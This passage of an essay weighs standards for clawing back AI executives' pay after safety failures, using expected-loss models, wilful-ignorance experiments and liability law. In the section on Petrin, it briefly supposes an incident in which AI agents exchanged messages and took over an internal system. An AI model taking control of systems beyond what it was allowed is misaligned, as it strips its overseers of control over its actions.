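- If the test finds a flaw, she can delay the release, which costs her 4.

If she skips the test, she releases the system without knowing whether it is flawed. The chance of a visible failure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so her expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 under the role-based and strict standards. Her expected loss is zero under a standard that requires actual knowledge.

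If she orders the test, it finds a flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. She then delays at a cost of 4, because releasing a system she knows is flawed would cost her 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average under any of the standards. The expected cost of delay is therefore 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. There is also a 0.1 chance that the system has a flaw and the test misses it. Half of those systems fail, which adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 under strict liability. She is not liable for these failures under the other two standards, provided that the test counts as a reasonable step under the role-based one.

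| | Actual knowledge | Role-based | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the test | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss with the test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gain from testing, before the cost of the test | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Under the actual-knowledge standard, the executive would refuse even a free test, because it could only oblige her to delay. Under strict liability, she would accept a test that cost her up to $100,000 in time and trouble. Under the role-based standard, she would accept a cost of up to $600,000, because the test also protects her if it misses the flaw.

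Legal economists reached a similar result for accident law in two 1992 papers, which found that strict liability gives people the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. One of the papers argued that negligence rules make the incentive too strong, since anyone who takes due care escapes liability altogether. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises both papers.

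That incentive is "too strong" only if the penalty is as large as the harm, and an executive's pay is usually much smaller. If a visible failure would cost the public $1 billion, a test that removes a 5% chance of it is worth $50 million before subtracting the cost of delay. The role-based standard is then better because its incentive is stronger.

The result also depends on how much pay is at stake. If delay cost the executive more than $5 million, she would release the system even after the test found the flaw, so the test would prevent nothing. Founders with billions of dollars in shares are in this position. Insurance also weakens the deterrent. If a policy that covered known flaws repaid half of what she lost, releasing a known flaw would cost her only $2.5 million on average. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner that found only 13 cases in 25 years in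 which outside directors paid out of their own pockets.

### When a board misjudges diligence

The role-based column assumes that the board can always tell whether the executive was diligent. Suppose instead that it makes mistakes. It sometimes blames an executive who ordered the test, and it sometimes excuses one who did not:

| How the board judges | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Gain from testing |
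|---|---|---|---|
| It is always right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| It is wrong one time in five | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| It is wrong one time in three | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
| It blames everyone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It excuses everyone who did not know of the flaw | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The role-based standard becomes strict liability if a board blames everyone after an accident, and an actual-knowledge standard if it excuses everyone who did not know. Wrongly excusing an executive who skipped the test weakens the incentive to order it twice as much as wrongly blaming one who ordered it, because failures are twice as common without the test. The record of Wells Fargo's pay committee before 2016 suggests that boards are prone to wrongly excusing executives.

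Judging diligence is hard in AI because there is no settled view of how much testing is enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described the science of evaluating what advanced AI systems can do and tend to do as "nascent", and noted that developers often discover unexpected behaviour only after release. A board can answer simpler questions more reliably, such as whether the executive ordered the agreed tests and read the results. A board that asked only those questions might be wrong much less often than one time in three.

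*Liability for Accidents*, a survey of accident law (Shavell 2005), describes the opposite effect. Mistaken courts tend to make people too careful, because extra care protects them if the court underestimates how careful they were. The model above leaves this out, since the executive can only test or not test. If she could choose how many tests to run, a slightly unreliable board might lead her to run more. But this works only while the board's verdict still depends heavily on what she did, because more testing won't protect her if the verdict is close to random.

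Shavell also identifies an advantage of strict liability. A court cannot include in its standard of care what it cannot observe, so that standard gives people no legal reason to be careful about it. Strict liability gives them a reason, because they pay for the harm however it came about. At an AI developer, for example, outsiders can count the tests but may not be able to tell how hard the testers tried to make the system misbehave.

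Strict liability is also the easiest of the three to prove. According to Shavell, a court applying it to accidents of this kind only needs to observe the harm, while a court judging negligence must also work out the right level of care and compare it with what the defendant did. A knowledge-based clawback requires evidence of what someone knew. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring AI developers, adds that no-fault rules leave defendants less room to argue their way out of liability.

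### Experiments on deliberate ignorance

The model assumes that people avoid inconvenient facts when it pays to do so. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested something similar in 2007, in an experiment that Spiekermann (2013) describes in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. Participants chose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger:

- Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1.
- Option B gave each of them $5.

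When participants could see all the amounts, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. In another version, they could see their own payment but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, in which case A was better for both. Participants could find out by clicking a button, at no cost.

Forty-four percent of participants chose without clicking, and 86% of them took the $6. Only 25% of those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's took it.

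Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025) reviewed the later research in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* and found that 1,492 of the 3,332 participants (45%) in 14 published studies that used the game chose not to look. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined a wider set of experiments with 6,531 participants. They found that 40% avoided the information, and that the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

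The pattern also appears outside Western countries. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) summarises an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which participants were less generous when they could stay ignorant. Publishing their choices online made almost no difference, but the audience was made up of strangers, and Molho thinks people who could affect a participant's future might have more influence.

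These experiments involve a few dollars and no professional duties, so the percentages don't measure how many executives would avoid a test. Grossman and Hua also note that some participants may not have been paying attention, and that several studies, including some in Norway, found no effect. But no participant stood to lose money by finding out. A clawback based on actual knowledge would give executives a financial reason to stay ignorant, in addition to whatever made the participants avoid the button.

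Grossman and Hua report that time pressure makes people less likely to look at the information, which is a concern when a company is racing to release a product. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when they were shown the information unless they declined it. An AI developer could therefore send serious test results to executives automatically, so that they would have to act deliberately to stay ignorant.

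Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation, that some participants sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure they would otherwise cause harm. An executive might feel the same way about a flaw she merely suspects. If so, a contract that requires her to find out whether it exists might change her behaviour more than a larger penalty would.

The people who judge executives may be lenient towards ignorance too. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) reports an experiment in which one person divided money and an observer could fine them. When the result was unfair, observers punished people who had not looked at the consequences for others less than people who had looked and chosen the same result. They punished those who had not looked more heavily, however, when the result was fair. Directors might therefore be too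 lenient with an ignorant executive after an accident. The experiment also suggests that people regard a failure to look as wrong in itself, which supports cutting pay for a skipped test even if nothing goes wrong.

### How far wilful blindness and "reason to know" close the gap

A knowledge-based clawback usually covers wilful blindness as well as actual knowledge, but the executive in the model would rarely count as wilfully blind. She thinks there is only a 20% chance of a flaw, while the U.S. Supreme Court's definition, as summarised on FindLaw, requires her to believe that a flaw is highly probable. She has also only failed to order a test, which a court might not count as a deliberate action to avoid the truth. She would count as wilfully blind if she cancelled a test after engineers had told her what it would probably find.

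"Reason to know" goes further. Under the definition a court quotes in CounselStack's *Zdunek v. Thomas*, a person has reason to know a fact if her information would lead a reasonably careful person to learn or infer it. CLM's *Unfair Standard?*, a trade magazine article, says the test depends on facts a person actually knew, not facts she should have known. An executive who had seen an earlier version of the system fail would have reason to know, but one who had arranged to hear nothing might not.

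Suppose that ordering the test would always excuse the executive, and that a board would find she had reason to know in some proportion of the failures that follow a skipped test. On average, skipping the test then costs her that proportion of $1 million, while ordering it costs her $400,000. She gains by testing only if the board would find she had reason to know in more than 40% of those failures. She would also have a motive to avoid early warnings, because they would give her reason to know. A clause can limit this by treating any safety report that reaches an executive's inbox as read.

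*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, relies on a stricter idea from product liability law, where courts have treated sellers as if they knew whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. The paper compares AI developers with a tugboat operator who failed to get the means to learn about a danger, and argues that developers have a weaker excuse because their systems already produce warning signs.

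In the model, this rule would hold the executive responsible for flaws the test would have found, but not for those it would have missed. Skipping the test would cost her 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, and ordering it would cost 0.4. Her gain from testing would be 0.1, the same as under strict liability. The role-based standard gives her a gain of 0.6 because she loses pay for skipping the test whether or not it would have found the flaw. A drafter who wants that stronger incentive should not let executives keep their pay by arguing that a proper test would have missed the problem. Excluding that argument also avoids having to decide what a test would have found, which is often impossible, as it was in Abarca's case.

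### Is it fair to take pay from someone who did not know?

The most common objection is that people deserve blame only for what they can control. This is a good objection to a strict clawback that takes a bonus from a finance chief with no role in testing, but it is much less persuasive when an executive could easily have found out about the flaw. Spiekermann argues that people have "obligations of inquiry" when they have a reasonable opportunity to learn something that would help them act better. On this view, an executive who skips an easy test is answerable for skipping it, because she controlled that choice even though she did not know about the flaw.

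Luck still matters under a role-based standard. In the model, nine out of ten executives who skip the test never have a visible failure and lose nothing, while the tenth loses $10 million for the same decision. A company could instead take $1 million from everyone who skips the test. The expected loss would be the same, and executives who made the same decision would be treated the same. But most of these lapses never lead to a visible failure, so the company would have to audit its executives' decisions to find them.

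Another argument is that returning a windfall doesn't require blame, which was Judge Snow's answer to Maynard Jenkins. In the model, the executive who releases a flawed system keeps $4 million that she would have lost by delaying it. If the flaw is discovered, the company can fairly say that she would not have had that money if everyone had known the truth. The company needs another reason to take the remaining $6 million.

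However, recovering only the $4 million would not deter her. Since a flawed system fails visibly only half the time, releasing one would cost her an average of $2 million, which is less than the cost of delay. The company would have to put more than $8 million at stake to make delay cheaper. So the windfall argument can justify taking money from innocent executives, but not taking enough to change what they do.

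High pay might justify the rest. The judge in the Purdue case linked the executives' pay to their responsibility, and an AI company could similarly say that part of a large bonus is payment for accepting the risk of losing it. Executives already accept a similar risk with their shares. When a recession lowers the share price, the chief executive bears the loss regardless of blame, and she keeps the gains when the price rises through luck.

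This argument works best for a senior executive who negotiated the term with her own lawyer before taking the job. It does not justify adding a clawback to awards that people have already earned, and it is weaker for a research manager who had to accept standard terms. Losing a bonus after a fatal accident also reflects worse on an executive's character than a falling share price does, because it looks like a finding of guilt. A company that adopts a strict clawback should therefore state publicly that using it doesn't imply fault.

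### How executives and companies might respond

Executives can be expected to ask for more pay in return for accepting the risk. Under strict liability, an executive who always orders the test still has a 5% chance of losing $10 million, so she would want at least $500,000 extra, and more if she dislikes risk. Under a role-based standard with a reliable board, she would need nothing extra. If the board wrongly blamed one diligent executive in five after a failure, she would want about $100,000 extra. Shavell similarly finds that strict liability is less attractive when the people who create a risk are more averse to bearing it than the victims are.

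A clawback can still work if the company raises the executive's pay. If the company adds $500,000 to her salary, she still loses $10 million after a failure, so she has the same reasons to test. The clawback becomes weaker if the company moves money from her bonus into salary that can't be clawed back.

Concealment is a more serious problem. Suppose the executive could hide some failures, so that a flawed release failed visibly a quarter of the time instead of half. Her expected loss without a test would fall from $1.0 million to $0.5 million. Hiding failures would be worth five times as much to her as testing under strict liability, but slightly less than testing under the role-based standard. Being able to hide failures would also make her more willing to release a system with a known flaw, since doing so would cost her only $2.5 million on average.

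A role-based standard gives companies a further reason to hide the cause of an incident, because the cause is evidence of who was careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, points to cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability encourages a company to hide that an incident happened, but gives it less reason to hide why. The paper recommends disclosure requirements and an anonymous national database of incidents. Anonymous reports would help other developers learn from a failure, but a board couldn't use them to decide anyone's pay. To encourage reports that a board can use, the clawback itself needs to recover less pay when an incident is reported promptly.

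Executives might also shift responsibility to their safety staff. A chief executive could draw up a list of responsibilities that made the head of safety answerable for every release without giving that person the power to stop one. The Park test helps guard against this by requiring authority as well as responsibility. A clawback could likewise apply only to people who could have stopped or delayed the release, and could protect anyone who had recommended a delay in writing and been overruled.

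Safety staff would be more likely to lose pay under a knowledge-based standard. Their job is to find flaws, so they are the people most likely to have known about one before it caused an accident. The hypothetical head of security in the previous section lost his bonus under the actual-knowledge standard for this reason.

The worst weakness of the role-based standard is paper compliance, in which executives order tests to protect themselves rather than to find flaws. The model shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose that the executive can choose a poor test that finds one flaw in ten, and that the board accepts it as a reasonable step:

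| | Test that finds half of flaws | Test that finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based: gain from testing | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Strict: gain from testing | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The executive prefers the better test under strict liability but the poor one under the role-based standard, where it excuses her just as well and is less likely to force a delay. TSB's migration showed that extensive paperwork doesn't guarantee that anyone has asked the important questions.

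A company can reduce this problem by checking the quality of its tests, for example by planting known flaws in a trial version of a system and counting how many the testers find. An executive who chose a test with a poor record would then lose the reasonable-steps defence. The company could also combine the standards, taking a small part of the bonus after any serious failure and the rest only from executives who had not taken reasonable steps. The strict part would give diligent executives some reason to care whether their tests worked, though it would have to be fairly large to outweigh the advantage of a poor test.

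Suppose the company takes a share *s* of the $10 million from everyone after a failure. The good test then costs the executive 0.4 + 0.5*s*, and the poor one costs her 0.08 + 0.9*s*, so she prefers the good test only if *s* is more than 0.8. At that level the clawback is nearly strict, so checking the tests is the better remedy.

### Petrin's case for moving responsibility to the company

Martin Petrin, a Canadian law professor, thinks AI will eventually make managers' personal fault much less important. Companies have traditionally been liable because someone working for them did something wrong. Petrin argues that as AI systems act more independently, it will become harder to trace harm to a particular human act or to show that anyone could have foreseen it. Rules that require knowledge or intent may fail altogether, because an AI system can cause harm without anyone having the necessary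 state of mind. Petrin therefore wants the company itself to owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake.

Some American courts already allow a version of this by adding together what different employees knew and treating the total as the company's knowledge. This approach would suit an incident in which one team knew that AI agents were exchanging messages, another knew that they had taken over an internal system, and nobody knew both. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a similar criminal offence, based on British law that makes a company guilty if it fails to prevent bribery or fraud by people acting for it, unless it had reasonable procedures in place.

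Petrin's argument counts strongly against knowledge-based clawbacks. Employees' combined knowledge can make a company liable, but it doesn't identify whose bonus the company should recover. If no single person knew enough to be at fault, everyone keeps their pay under this standard.

It does much less damage to a role-based standard, and some of what Petrin writes supports one. Petrin thinks that harm with no responsible person or company behind it will be rare, because harm usually results from failures in areas such as design, testing and supervision. A company can put a named executive in charge of each of these. Petrin also expects managers to remain responsible for setting up proper systems and controls. In a blog post for Oxford's law faculty, Petrin (2026) predicts that in the long run this may be the only basis for judging them. The British regulator judged Abarca in much the same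 way.

Petrin goes further and suggests that managers' personal liability may no longer matter once AI systems make most of the decisions. The best answer is that if managers contribute too little to be responsible when an AI system fails, it is hard to explain why they should receive millions of dollars when it succeeds. A company could accept this and stop paying such bonuses, which would leave little to claw back. If it kept paying them and only the company were liable, shareholders would bear most of the cost of a failure, while the managers who set the testing budget would keep the rewards of an early release.
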